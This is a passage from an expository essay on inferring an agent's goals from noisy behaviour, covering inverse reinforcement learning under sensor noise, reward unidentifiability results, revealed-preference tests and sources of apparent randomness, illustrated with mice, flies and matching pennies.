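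Shahryari and Doshi's method keeps a probability for every path the patroller could have taken. It starts with a guess at the patroller's reward function, works out how probable each path is given that guess and the sounds, revises the guess to fit the weighted paths, and repeats. Paths with impossible jumps get almost no weight. A simpler approach is to pick the position and action that best explain each reading, then run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the result. That approach ignores how the patroller moves, so a burst of background noise can put it at the far end of the corridor for one moment and back again the next.

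They tested this with real robots, giving the intruder 30 minutes to listen and then reach its target unseen. It succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts with their method, 4 of 10 when it used the most likely reading at each moment, and 1 of 10 when it set off after a random wait. With so few attempts, the difference between 7 and 4 could easily be luck, although their simulations also favoured the full method. The intruder's two sensors had different amounts of noise, but it used the range finder only when the patroller was in view and the microphone only when it wasn't. Their readings therefore couldn't be checked against each other, as those from the two cameras can, and the method relied on a model of the sensors' errors supplied beforehand.

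Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, also consider gaps in the recording. They assume that the learner is given the locations of the gaps and the sensor error rate in each situation. Their method searches for the reward function with the highest posterior probability, adding up the probabilities of all the ways the gaps could have been filled. The observations on either side of a gap narrow down the possibilities considerably, because someone seen in two places a moment apart can only have taken certain routes between them. The formula has no separate term for how likely each situation is to be hidden, so a gap doesn't count as evidence as it should in the example of the mouse and the shelf.

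In one of Suresh and Doshi's tests, a drone watches a fugitive cross a grid of 16 squares. When the fugitive reaches its goal, the drone's sensors place it one square back 30% of the time. A learner that treated these readings as accurate might infer that the fugitive kept turning back. Suresh and Doshi gave the error rate to both their new method and an earlier one, then compared the two. They hid between 10% and 40% of the path, and in separate runs raised the noise from 20% to 45%. Both methods got worse, but the new one did so more slowly.

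In another experiment, a robot learned to sort onions from 12 recordings of a person throwing away the blemished ones. The vision software misread about 30% of what happened, and passers-by blocked the camera about four times per recording. The robot then sorted 50 artificial onions with each method.

| | New method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Onions put in the bin | 25 | 26 |
| of which blemished (precision) | 23 (92%) | 16 (62%) |
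| Share of all blemished onions binned (recall) | 23 of 30 (77%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The difference in precision is too large to be explained by chance, but the difference in recall isn't. The new method also learned more than ten times faster. The scores depend partly on how well the robot could see while sorting, since it used the same kind of vision software to find the onions.

Both papers measure success by how much reward the learner would lose, under the expert's reward function, if it copied the behaviour it inferred. Shahryari and Doshi chose this measure because two very different reward functions can lead to nearly the same behaviour. Sorting onions well therefore shows that a robot has learned what to do with them, but it is weaker evidence that the robot has found the person's actual reward function.

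### When the estimate is sure to converge

The evidence for the robots' methods is experimental, but Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, prove that under certain conditions an observer's estimate must approach the truth as records accumulate, a property statisticians call consistency. They study a decision-maker who repeatedly solves an optimisation problem as circumstances change. The observer knows the circumstances and the form of the problem, but not some numbers in it, θ, that describe the decision-maker's preferences. The observer sees each decision with an error added, and estimates θ by finding the value whose predicted decisions have the smallest average squared distance from the recorded ones.

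They prove consistency if the following conditions hold, along with some technical ones:

- The errors average to zero, and they are independent of both the circumstances and the true decision.
- Any other value of θ would lead to different decisions in circumstances that actually arise.
- The best decision is almost always unique.

The first condition rules out most of the problems the glare causes. Suppose someone sets the heating to a preferred temperature θ, and an observer averages the recorded settings. If the errors average to zero, the average approaches θ as more settings are recorded. If the thermometer reads half a degree too high, the average approaches θ + 0.5 just as quickly.

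The mouse's camera fails this condition even without glare. If a left turn is recorded as −1 and a right turn as +1, an error can only raise the record of a left turn and lower that of a right turn, so the error depends on the decision. The conditions are sufficient for consistency but not necessary, and the observer can still find the mouse's goal if e is known and isn't 0.5. Aswani and colleagues also count a decision-maker's own mistakes as noise, but their theorem covers those mistakes only if they meet the same condition. A soft-optimal agent's mistakes don't, because they become rarer as the stakes rise.

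Their simulations compare this estimate with two earlier methods, one by Keshavarz and colleagues and one by Bertsimas and colleagues. Both earlier methods choose the θ that minimizes how far the recorded decisions fall short of optimal. In one simulation, the decision-maker picks a number x between −1 and 1 to minimize (θ + u)x, where u is a known circumstance and the true θ is 1. The table shows the average error in the estimate of θ.

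| Records | Closest decisions | Keshavarz and colleagues | Bertsimas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.82 | 0.48 |

The earlier methods settle on a wrong answer, and Aswani and colleagues prove that they aren't consistent in general. The noise changes the recorded decision, but these methods measure how much it changes the decision's value. The two effects can differ greatly when the best choice is at the edge of what is allowed. In a second simulation, where more of the best choices were away from the edge, the errors after 1,000 records were 0.006, 0.024 and 0.30. The figure of 0.0009 somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the method tried only a finite grid of values and the true θ was at the end of the range.

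Noise also makes the computation harder. With perfect records, the time needed to solve this kind of problem grows moderately with its size. The problem becomes NP-hard when the records are noisy, meaning no known method is fast in every case. The method in the table tries each value on a grid, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of unknown preferences. Aswani and colleagues recommend it for no more than about five preferences.

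A weaker guarantee holds when the observer's model of the decision-maker is wrong. There is then no true θ, but if the model always predicts a single best decision (more exactly, if its objective is strictly convex), the estimate's predictions still approach the best the model can make. The observer may therefore predict well using a θ that doesn't describe anyone's preferences.

### Consistent shoppers with inconsistent records

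Economists have asked the more basic question of whether the behaviour in noisy records fits any goal at all. In revealed preference theory, someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another shows that they prefer the first. If they later buy the second when they could have afforded the first, no fixed set of preferences explains both purchases.

A small recording error can create such a contradiction. Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a shopper spends 31 on 11 apples and 10 pears. The next week the prices are reversed, and she spends 31 on 10 apples and 11 pears. Each week the other basket would have cost 32, so if she had only 31 to spend, the two purchases are consistent. Now suppose a survey records the first basket as 9 apples and 12 pears, which would have cost 33. By this record, she could have afforded the second basket in the first week, for 32,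 and the first basket in the second week, for 30, so she appears to prefer each basket to the other.

Aguiar and Kashaev simulated consistent households and added measurement error to the data. A standard test that assumes perfect records wrongly rejected them in 79.4% of cases. But an observer can't allow for every possible error, because some pattern of errors would make any purchases look consistent, so the test could never reject. The economist Hal Varian proposed a statistical test in 1985, but according to Aguiar and Kashaev it requires knowing the probability distribution of the errors. Their own test requires only that some chosen feature of the errors averages to zero. For household surveys, they assume that people report total spending correctly on average, even if they consistently overstate some items and understate others. If the assumption holds and the sample is large, the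 test wrongly rejects consistent households no more often than a chosen rate, such as 5%, and almost always detects inconsistent ones.

Aguiar and Kashaev applied the new test to Spanish survey data on 185 people living alone and 2,004 couples, each followed for four quarters, to see whether these households spread their spending over time according to fixed preferences and a constant discount on the future. The standard test rejected this for 84.3% of the people living alone. The new test didn't reject it for them as a group but did reject it for the couples, perhaps because a couple combines two sets of preferences. The result depends on the assumption about total spending, which Aguiar and Kashaev support with checks against official records in Denmark and Sweden because no such check exists for Spain.

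The second application was to a laboratory experiment in which people divided a budget by clicking on a graph. The result depended on where the errors came from. If people saw the prices correctly but clicked inaccurately, the test strongly rejected the hypothesis that they were maximising anything. It didn't reject that hypothesis if they clicked accurately but misread the prices.

When the data pass the test, the observer still learns little about what any one person wants. Because the records contain errors, Aguiar and Kashaev can't recover individual preferences in the traditional way and have to study the population instead. In the Spanish data, they couldn't even determine how heavily households discounted the future, although they could test whether the discount was constant.

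## Goals that no behaviour can tell apart

Suppose the observer has watched the mouse long enough to know its policy exactly. They can predict how often it will go left tomorrow, but they may still not know what it wants. A range of reward functions will usually fit its behaviour even if the observer knows its planner, which is how it turns its goal into actions, and every reward function will fit if they don't.

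### Rewards that fit the same choices

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why an observer can't determine the reward function of an agent that never makes mistakes. A reward function that gives every situation the same number makes every action optimal, so it fits anything the agent does. Adding the same number to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the agent's choices unchanged, so an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The observed behaviour may also fit several reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in other environments.

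Amin and Singh treat shifting and rescaling as a change of units, like counting in cents instead of dollars. The constant reward is a harder problem because an agent that doesn't care what happens may behave exactly like one that does, so no experiment can rule out indifference. They therefore require an algorithm to find the right reward function only when the agent cares about something.

An experimenter can reduce the remaining ambiguity by changing the environment. Suppose a mouse that never makes mistakes prefers cheese to seeds and seeds to water. We can call the value of cheese 1 and the value of water 0, since that only sets the scale. The value of seeds is then between 0 and 1, but choices among the three won't show where. To find out, the experimenter puts seeds in one arm of a maze and a hatch in the other. The hatch drops cheese with probability *p* and water otherwise, so the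 mouse will choose it if *p* is greater than the value of seeds. If the mouse chooses the hatch at *p* = 0.5, seeds are worth less than 0.5, and the next maze can use 0.25. Each maze halves the range, so ten mazes locate the value of seeds to within 0.001.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely decide where each action leads needs only a logarithmic number of environments to recover an agent's reward function, apart from its units. If the experimenter must choose from a fixed set of environments, repeatedly picking the most informative one is close to the best strategy.

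### What mistakes reveal

A mouse that makes mistakes can reveal how much it values seeds, relative to cheese and water, in a single maze. Suppose a soft-optimal mouse at a three-way junction goes to cheese 60% of the time, seeds 30% and water 10%. Under the soft-optimal formula, the log of the ratio between two of these probabilities equals β times the difference in value. Cheese is therefore worth ln 6 / β more than water, and seeds are worth ln 3 / β more than water. On a scale where water is 0 and cheese is 1, seeds are worth ln 3 / ln 6 ≈ 0.61, whatever β is. A mouse that never made mistakes would always go to the cheese, which would show only that it values cheese most.

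Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, make this point more generally. They represent different kinds of irrationality as changes to the equation a rational planner solves, and show that irrationality can increase the mutual information between policy and reward, which is the average amount by which learning the policy reduces uncertainty about the reward. A robot with the correct model of a person's irrationality can then infer more about the reward than it could from a perfectly rational person.

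The robot does need the correct model of human behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in the same study, wrong models could lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Mistakes also make learning slower. One choice by an error-free mouse shows which food it likes best, but if the mouse makes mistakes, it takes hundreds of runs to estimate choice probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% well enough to place the seeds.

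Noise also helps in tasks with many steps. Skalse and Abate prove in *Partial Identifiability* that a soft-optimal policy contains enough information to work out which of any two policies in the same environment would give the agent more reward. An error-free policy generally shows only which policies are best. The exception is an environment with one situation and two actions, like the mouse's original junction.

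### A reward function for every policy

When actions have later consequences, several reward functions can fit even a soft-optimal policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which ones. Their agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. In each situation, the bonus is the entropy of the agent's policy multiplied by the noise scale λ, which is 1/β. At a single junction, this agent behaves exactly like the soft-optimal mouse. In longer tasks, it also takes later bonuses into account.

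Let v(s) be the total that the agent expects from situation s onwards, bonuses included. Let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. An action a is worth its immediate reward r(s,a) plus γE[v(s′)], where E[v(s′)] is the average value of the situation that comes next. The agent's policy is then

π(a|s) = exp((r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s)) / λ).

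Subtracting v(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

The observer knows everything on the right except v. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can pick any number for v in each situation and calculate r from the formula, and an agent with that reward function will have exactly the observed policy. To prove this, they show that the chosen numbers are the agent's values. The error in any situation is at most γ times the largest error in the situations that can follow it, so the largest error overall is at most γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, the largest error must be zero.

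Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With *n* situations and *k* actions, a reward function has *nk* numbers. The policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each situation add up to 1. That leaves *n* numbers free, one for each situation.

Suppose the mouse has to walk along a passage after the junction before it reaches the food, and that γ = 0.5. It goes left 80% of the time. It may care only about the turn, with left worth +1 and right −1, or only about the food, with the cheese worth +2 and the water −2. The food comes one step later, so at the junction it counts for +1 or −1, and the mouse again goes left 80% of the time. If the mouse cares about both, with the turn worth ±x and the food ±y, any x and y with x + 0.5y = 1 will give the same policy.

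Within this maze, it doesn't matter which of these reward functions the observer picks, because they all rank the possible policies in the same order. It does matter if the maze changes. If we swap the cheese and the water, a mouse that likes turning left will carry on as before, just as the clockwork mouse did, while a mouse that cares only about food will mostly go right.

The simplest choice is v = 0 everywhere, which leaves

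r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s).

With this reward function, exp(r/λ) is just π(a|s), and these probabilities add up to 1, so v is zero. Every policy that gives each action some probability is therefore soft-optimal for its own log-probabilities. For the mouse at its original junction, with λ = 1/ln 2, the log-probability reward is −0.32 for going left and −2.32 for going right. These differ by 2, just as +1 and −1 do. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume that v is constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent is myopic.

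The clockwork mouse has a log-probability reward as well, and so does a language model that gives every possible next word some probability. Finding a reward function that fits a system's behaviour is therefore not evidence that the system has a goal, because the reward function may only restate the policy. A fit becomes evidence when it could have failed, for example because the same reward function has to explain behaviour in several settings.

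### Separating present rewards from future ones

Suppose a second mouse has the same reward function but less patience, with γ = 0.25. If the mice like only the left turn itself, the second mouse will also go left 80% of the time. If they care only about food, the cheese and water will count for just +0.5 and −0.5 at the junction, and the second mouse will go left 67% of the time. If it goes left 74% of the time, then x + 0.25y = 0.75. Together with x + 0.5y = 1, this gives x = 0.5 and y = 1, so both mice like the left turn, but they like the cheese twice as much.

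Changing the maze can also distinguish the mice's goals. After the food is swapped, the first mouse's preference for the left arm is x − 0.5y. This is zero with these values, so the mouse should go left half the time.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two soft-optimal agents share a reward function but have different discount factors, or live in sufficiently different environments, their policies determine the reward function up to an added constant. There may also be no reward function that fits both agents. For example, a third mouse with γ = 0 should go left 67% of the time. If it doesn't, the observer has assumed something false about the three mice.

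The settings have to differ in the right ways. In the maze with the passage, every run ends with one food or the other, so adding 10 to the value of both wouldn't change what any of these mice do. The observer can therefore learn how much better cheese is than water, but not whether the mice enjoy eating at all. The calculation for the two mice avoided this problem by assuming that one food's value was the negative of the other's.

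*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that an observer can run in advance. For two agents in the same environment with different discount factors, the test compares where one action leads with where each other action leads, in every situation. The number of independent comparisons, which is the rank of a matrix, must be one less than the number of situations. The maze has four situations (the junction, the two passages and the end), so it needs three independent comparisons. It supplies only one, because the mouse has a real choice only at the junction. The paper also gives versions of the test for different environments and for three or more agents.

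Passing the test doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate if the settings are nearly the same. Suppose the observer's figure for the first mouse is 81% instead of the true 80%. Getting even that close takes about 1,600 runs. If the two discount factors are 0.5 and 0.25, the estimate of y will be off by about 0.18. If they are 0.5 and 0.49, it will be off by about 4.6, when the true value is 1. The observer may also not know exactly where the actions lead, and Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in that knowledge can make the test itself misleading.

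Some preferences stay hidden however many agents the observer watches. Suppose the mouse likes warm days, and each warm day adds 5 to its reward whatever it does. It can't change the weather, so every policy gains the same amount and the mouse behaves just as it would if it disliked warm days. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the situation includes an exogenous variable, one whose next value depends only on its current value. They mention that such variables arise in stock markets and customer demand. Observing more experts then can't identify the full reward function, even if the variable behaves differently in each expert's environment. An observer doesn't need to know whether the mouse likes warm days to predict what it will do, but the preference matters to someone who can heat the maze and wants to know whether the mouse would like that.

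Rolland and colleagues suggest two ways round this. One is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as the direction of the turn and the type of food. Having fewer features makes the weights easier to find, which is why two mice were enough to find x and y. The other is to look only for a good policy for a new environment, instead of the true reward function. They give conditions under which any reward function that fits two experts will produce such a policy.

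### Opposite goals with opposite planners

So far we have assumed the observer knows that the mouse is soft-optimal and knows its λ. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore its reward function and always produce the same policy. An observer who knows nothing about the planner therefore can't rule out any reward function.

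The table shows three very different descriptions of the mouse at its original junction. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same argument using policies without randomness.

| Planner | Value of cheese (left) | Value of water (right) | Chance of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal, β = ln 2 | +1 | −1 | 80% |
| Anti-rational, β = −ln 2 | −1 | +1 | 80% |
| Indifferent, goes left 80% of the time whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 80% |

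The anti-rational planner favours whatever is worse for the mouse. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged, so a mouse that wants water and plans anti-rationally behaves exactly like a mouse that wants cheese and plans well.

False or unusual beliefs can have the same effect as a backwards planner, and sound less far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, whose hand beats anything her opponent Bob could hold except four tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think four tens are unlikely, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. In this hand, her two possible reward functions are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action.

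An observer who wants to help can do a lot of damage by choosing the wrong description. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best available policy. If a robot brings cheese when the mouse wants water, the regret is 2, the largest possible here. If the robot tosses a coin to choose, the average regret is 1 whichever the mouse wants. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the robot does, its regret is at least half the maximum under some reward function that fits the mouse's behaviour, so no policy can guarantee less regret than the coin toss.

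Watching the mouse in more mazes doesn't help identify its goal. Swapping the food distinguished the real mouse from the clockwork one because they behaved differently after the swap. But suppose the observer learns that the real mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time in every possible maze. A mouse that wants water and always plans backwards would do the same, and so would a machine built to follow the rule "go to the cheese 80% of the time". A new maze can only rule out a description that predicts different behaviour there, and these three descriptions predict the same behaviour in every maze. The impatient mouse was informative earlier because the observer had assumed that both mice were soft-optimal.

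People do seem to learn about others by watching them in new situations. For example, we could find out what Alice wants by seeing how she plays when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but say it works because we already assume a great deal about how other people think. Here, we assume that Alice makes sensible use of what she knows about Bob's hand.

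### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

A scientist would probably explain a mouse's behaviour by saying that it wants cheese, rather than that it wants water but always plans backwards, because the first explanation is simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether a preference for simplicity is enough to choose between such explanations. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a complete description of something.

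They first show that a planner and reward function together cannot be much simpler than the policy they produce. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy.

They then use the policy to build two planner-reward pairs that explain nothing. One short instruction turns the policy into an indifferent planner, which they pair with a reward of zero. Another creates a reward function that gives 1 to every action the policy takes and 0 to every other action. They pair this with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which reproduces the policy. This reward function copies the policy, as the log-probability reward does for a soft-optimal agent. Both pairs are only slightly longer than the policy, so they are among the simplest that fit.

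If a planner and a reward function together fit the behaviour, negating both produces another pair that fits and is about equally complex. Choosing the simpler pair therefore can't reliably distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

If the sensible mouse takes a slightly shorter program to describe than the backwards one, the difference may come from the choice of programming language and have nothing to do with the mouse. Even a small difference matters under a prior that halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of program, since ten extra bits for the minus signs would make the backwards mouse 1,024 times less likely. But program length depends on the language, and the difference between two languages can be arbitrarily large. A language could just as well take the backwards planner as basic and build the sensible one from it, because negating both parts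 twice restores the original pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann also suspect that for humans the true pair is much more complex than the empty ones. An account of what someone wants has to specify which of their actions were mistakes, and how bad each mistake was. One example they give is anchoring, where irrelevant numbers affect people's decisions. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such details. Their claim about complexity is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments. If it's right, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answer for humans. The problem of opposite goals remains even if the conjecture is wrong.

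Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. The indifferent planner is still among the simplest options when running time is taken into account. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours a reward of zero, and penalising only complicated planners favours the planner that copies the policy from its reward function. Even if the planner and the reward function had to be about equally complex, Armstrong and Mindermann expect that one could still build empty explanations by dividing the copied policy between them.

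### Assuming or learning how an agent errs

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them. They think people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

The observer can infer the mouse's goal from the weak assumption that it chooses what it wants more often than not, since only cheese then fits its behaviour. People's goals are harder to infer. Researchers have built methods that infer a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, but these methods can correct only for the biases that someone thought to include. People also disagree about which choices are rational. Slovic and Tversky found this disagreement when they asked people about the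 Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. An observer who asks people which of their choices were mistakes may therefore get an answer that depends on how the question was asked.

Another approach is to learn how an agent errs when its goal is already known. A researcher could keep a mouse without water for a day, so that it presumably wants water, and then record how often it goes to the water. If it does so 80% of the time, the researcher can assume that mice with unknown goals also choose what they want 80% of the time. If it does so 20% of the time, the mouse is a backwards planner. The three descriptions in the table would no longer be equally good, because they make different predictions about a mouse that is known to want water.

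But the researcher has to assume the known goals, such as that a thirsty mouse wants water. This is a normative assumption, although hardly anyone would dispute it. The researcher also assumes that mice make mistakes at the same rate when they want cheese as when they want water. For people, the known cases would probably be simple tasks with obvious goals, while the unknown ones include careers and politics, where people may make quite different mistakes. According to *Partial Identifiability*, Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the model of behaviour and the reward function in separate steps and concluded that this approach has significant practical difficulties.

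### How wrong the model of mistakes can be

Neither approach will produce a perfect model of how people behave, so it matters how much a wrong model distorts the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate ask when an observer with the wrong model will still infer a good reward function, given unlimited data. A good reward function could mean one that has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, one that ranks all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters if the observer can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the others.

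| What the observer assumes | Finds the best policies if | Ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal agent | every action has some chance, and the best is always the most likely | the agent is soft-optimal, with any β |
| Agent with a bonus for unpredictability | no simple condition known | the agent has such a bonus, of any size |
| Agent that never errs | the assumption is exactly right | almost never, even if the assumption is right |

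Under the condition in the first row, an observer who uses the soft-optimal model can find the best policies without knowing the pattern of mistakes. Agents that choose a random action 20% of the time meet this condition, and so do agents whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The condition is also necessary. If people usually do the wrong thing in even one situation, out of habit or temptation, the guarantee fails, because the observer will conclude that the most common action there is the best one.

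The condition also fails for the agents that Cao and colleagues study, although their model looks very similar. Suppose a passage on the left leads to one food worth 1, and a room on the right contains four foods worth 0.9 each. Going left is best. But an agent with λ = 1/ln 2 gets a bonus of 2 for choosing at random among four equally good foods, so going right is worth 2.9 to it. Ignoring discounting, it will go right 79% of the time. An observer who assumes that the agent is an ordinary soft-optimal one will conclude that the foods on the right are much better than the one on the left.

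Errors about the environment can do more damage than errors about β. Suppose the mouse likes cheese and goes left 80% of the time, but the observer wrongly believes that a loose panel in the left arm drops the mouse into a pit 1% of the time. A reward of −2 for cheese and +298 for the pit would then fit the behaviour, because the average reward for going left would be 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × 298 = +1. The real maze has no pit, so the mouse would be better off with water (−1) than with cheese (−2) under the inferred reward function, even though the observer misjudged a probability by only 0.01.

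A small error about patience can have the same effect. Suppose the observer believes γ is 0.5 when it is really 0.48. One reward function that fits gives the left turn −49 at once and +100 a step later, and gives the right turn +49 and then −100. The left turn is worth −49 + 50 = +1 at γ = 0.5 but −49 + 48 = −1 at γ = 0.48, where the mouse should go right.

Skalse and Abate prove that such failures are possible however small the observer's error about the discount factor or the environment. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a value near 0 means that a policy chosen using one can't score badly on the other. With any such error, the observer can't guarantee that the inferred reward function differs from the true one by less than 0.5, a difference at which two reward functions are nearly unrelated. The result covers every model of behaviour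 in the table.

These are worst cases, and the ones above depend on strange rewards. Few observers would seriously consider a mouse that values falling into a pit at 298, and a prior that made such values very unlikely would remove most of the danger. Skalse and Abate also show that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the reward. This result depends on strange rewards too, because their proof uses reward functions close to zero. If cheese is worth +0.001 and water −0.001, the mouse goes left 50.03% of the time, and a tiny error in that figure would reverse the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding reward functions this close to zero, since few agents are likely to have them. Any such restriction is a further assumption about what the agent wants, made before the observer has seen it act.

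## Where residual unpredictability comes from

The mouse's residual unpredictability is 0.500 nats per run, or 0.722 bits. Bits are more convenient here because a fair coin has exactly 1. An observer with a wrong model has a higher average loss, and the excess over 0.722 bits is the part the observer could avoid.

### Entropy and the penalty for a wrong model

Let p be the true probability of each action, given what the observer can see, and let q be the probability the observer predicts. Then

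average log-loss = H(p) + D(p‖q),

where H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy and D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q) is the penalty for using the wrong probabilities. The penalty is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. The overconfident observer who expects a left turn 95% of the time has an average loss of 0.924 bits, of which 0.722 is entropy and 0.202 is penalty.

More data, more computation and a better model can all reduce the penalty, but not the entropy, which depends on what the observer can see. Suppose the mouse slips only when a floor panel vibrates, which happens on 20% of runs. An observer with a vibration sensor can predict every turn, so the entropy falls from 0.722 bits to zero even though the mouse hasn't changed. Replacing a camera that errs one time in ten with a perfect one also lowers the entropy of the record, from 0.827 bits to 0.722.

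The only unpredictability that can never be reduced is the entropy left for an observer who sees everything that bears on the action. No experiment can prove that an observer sees everything relevant, since another sensor might always help. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001) lists five reasons why a process may look random, all of which can arise in a system that follows exact rules. The observer may not know the rules, tiny differences may grow into large ones, the observer's way of describing the process may hide a pattern, the measurements may be poor or too few, or the calculation may be too hard.

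One of their examples is a source that repeats the same 16 symbols forever. An observer who knows the cycle and the current place in it never makes a mistake. Finding that place takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. An observer who measures the entropy of blocks of 16 symbols and divides by 16 will therefore estimate 0.25 bits of randomness per symbol, although the source has none. With blocks of 100 symbols, the estimate is 0.04.

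Pooling different individuals can also create apparent randomness. Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021), in *Collective action or individual choice*, describe a T-shaped maze in which about 70% of fruit flies choose the bright arm and 30% the dark one. Knowing only these percentages leaves an observer with 0.881 bits of uncertainty about each fly's choice. If 70% of the flies always chose the light and the rest never did, seeing each fly choose once would remove that uncertainty, but if every fly had the same 70% chance, an earlier trial wouldn't help. *Predictable or Not* quotes the biologist Seymour Benzer, who separated the flies that ran toward a light from those that didn't, retested both groups and found that the same percentage ran again. Steymans and colleagues conclude that both individual character and spontaneity contribute, so knowing a fly's past choices should reduce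 the uncertainty somewhat.

More variety between individuals can make each one easier to predict. In *Development under predation risk increases serotonin-signaling, variability of turning behavior and survival*, 153 flies reared with spiders differed more in their preference for left or right turns than 143 flies reared without them (a typical deviation of 0.11 against 0.08). Neither group as a whole favoured a side, so an observer who pools the flies would find 1 bit of uncertainty per turn in both groups. An observer who tracks each fly should predict turns slightly better in the group reared with spiders, because those flies have stronger individual biases.

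### Four systems that each cost one bit

Suppose four hidden systems each output "left" or "right" at every step. An observer who always assigns each direction a probability of 50% has a log-loss of exactly 1 bit per step, and counting the lefts and rights won't improve on that for any of the systems.

The first system is an ideal fair coin, whose entropy is 1 bit whatever the observer does.

The second is a pseudo-random generator, a program that computes its whole output from a starting number called the seed. Suppose the observer knows the program but not its 32-bit seed. There are about 4.3 billion possible seeds, and each output rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. After 42 outputs, the chance that any wrong seed still fits is about one in a thousand. From then on the entropy is practically zero, so a loss of 1 bit is entirely penalty, and the observer can remove it by trying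 every seed. With a 128-bit seed, trying them all at a trillion a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. The record would still contain enough information to predict the next output, but nobody could extract it that way.

The third system is the logistic map, which turns a number x between 0 and 1 into the next one by the rule

x → 4x(1 − x).

It reports "left" if x is below 0.5 and "right" otherwise. If the starting value comes from the map's long-run distribution, the reports are statistically identical to coin tosses, so no computation on past reports can help an observer predict the next one. Measuring x precisely does help, but each further decimal place lets the observer predict only about three more reports. For example, starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 give the same first eight reports and differ on the ninth.

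The fourth plays matching pennies, with "left" standing for heads and "right" for tails. Two players simultaneously choose heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the first player chooses heads with probability p, its average winnings are 2p − 1 when the second plays heads and 1 − 2p when the second plays tails. Unless p is 0.5, one of these is negative, and an opponent who works out p can exploit it. The first player therefore does best to use a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. The same reasoning applies to the second player. When both play heads half the time, neither can gain by changing strategy, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

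| System | Entropy given a long record | Penalty for predicting 50% | What would reduce the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 bit | 0 | nothing |
| Generator with a hidden seed | 0 | 1 bit | computation |
| Logistic map | 1 bit | 0 | a more precise measurement of x |
| Equilibrium player | 1 bit | 0 | seeing how the player randomises |

Only the fourth system pursues a goal, yet all four are equally unpredictable to the naive observer. Learning that the player wants to match doesn't help the observer predict its moves, because the best way to pursue that goal is to be unpredictable. A small residual isn't a good test of agency either, since a mouse that always goes to the cheese and a toy that always turns left both have no residual unpredictability. The size of the residual therefore can't distinguish agents from other systems, although philosophers have drawn several other conclusions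 from unpredictability.

### Changing what the player wins

An observer can separate the four by changing the payoffs. Suppose the first player now wins 2 if both coins show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and still loses 1 otherwise. The second player's payoffs are the exact opposite. If the first player chooses heads with probability p, its average winnings are

- 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 when the second player chooses heads
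- −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p when the second player chooses tails.

The first player's guaranteed average winnings are highest, at 0.2 per round, when p = 0.4, where heads and tails are equally good replies for the second player. If the first player kept playing heads 50% of the time, the second player could hold those winnings to zero by always choosing tails. The first player should therefore reduce the rate of heads to 40%. The coin, the generator and the logistic map don't respond to the payoffs, so they stay at 50%.

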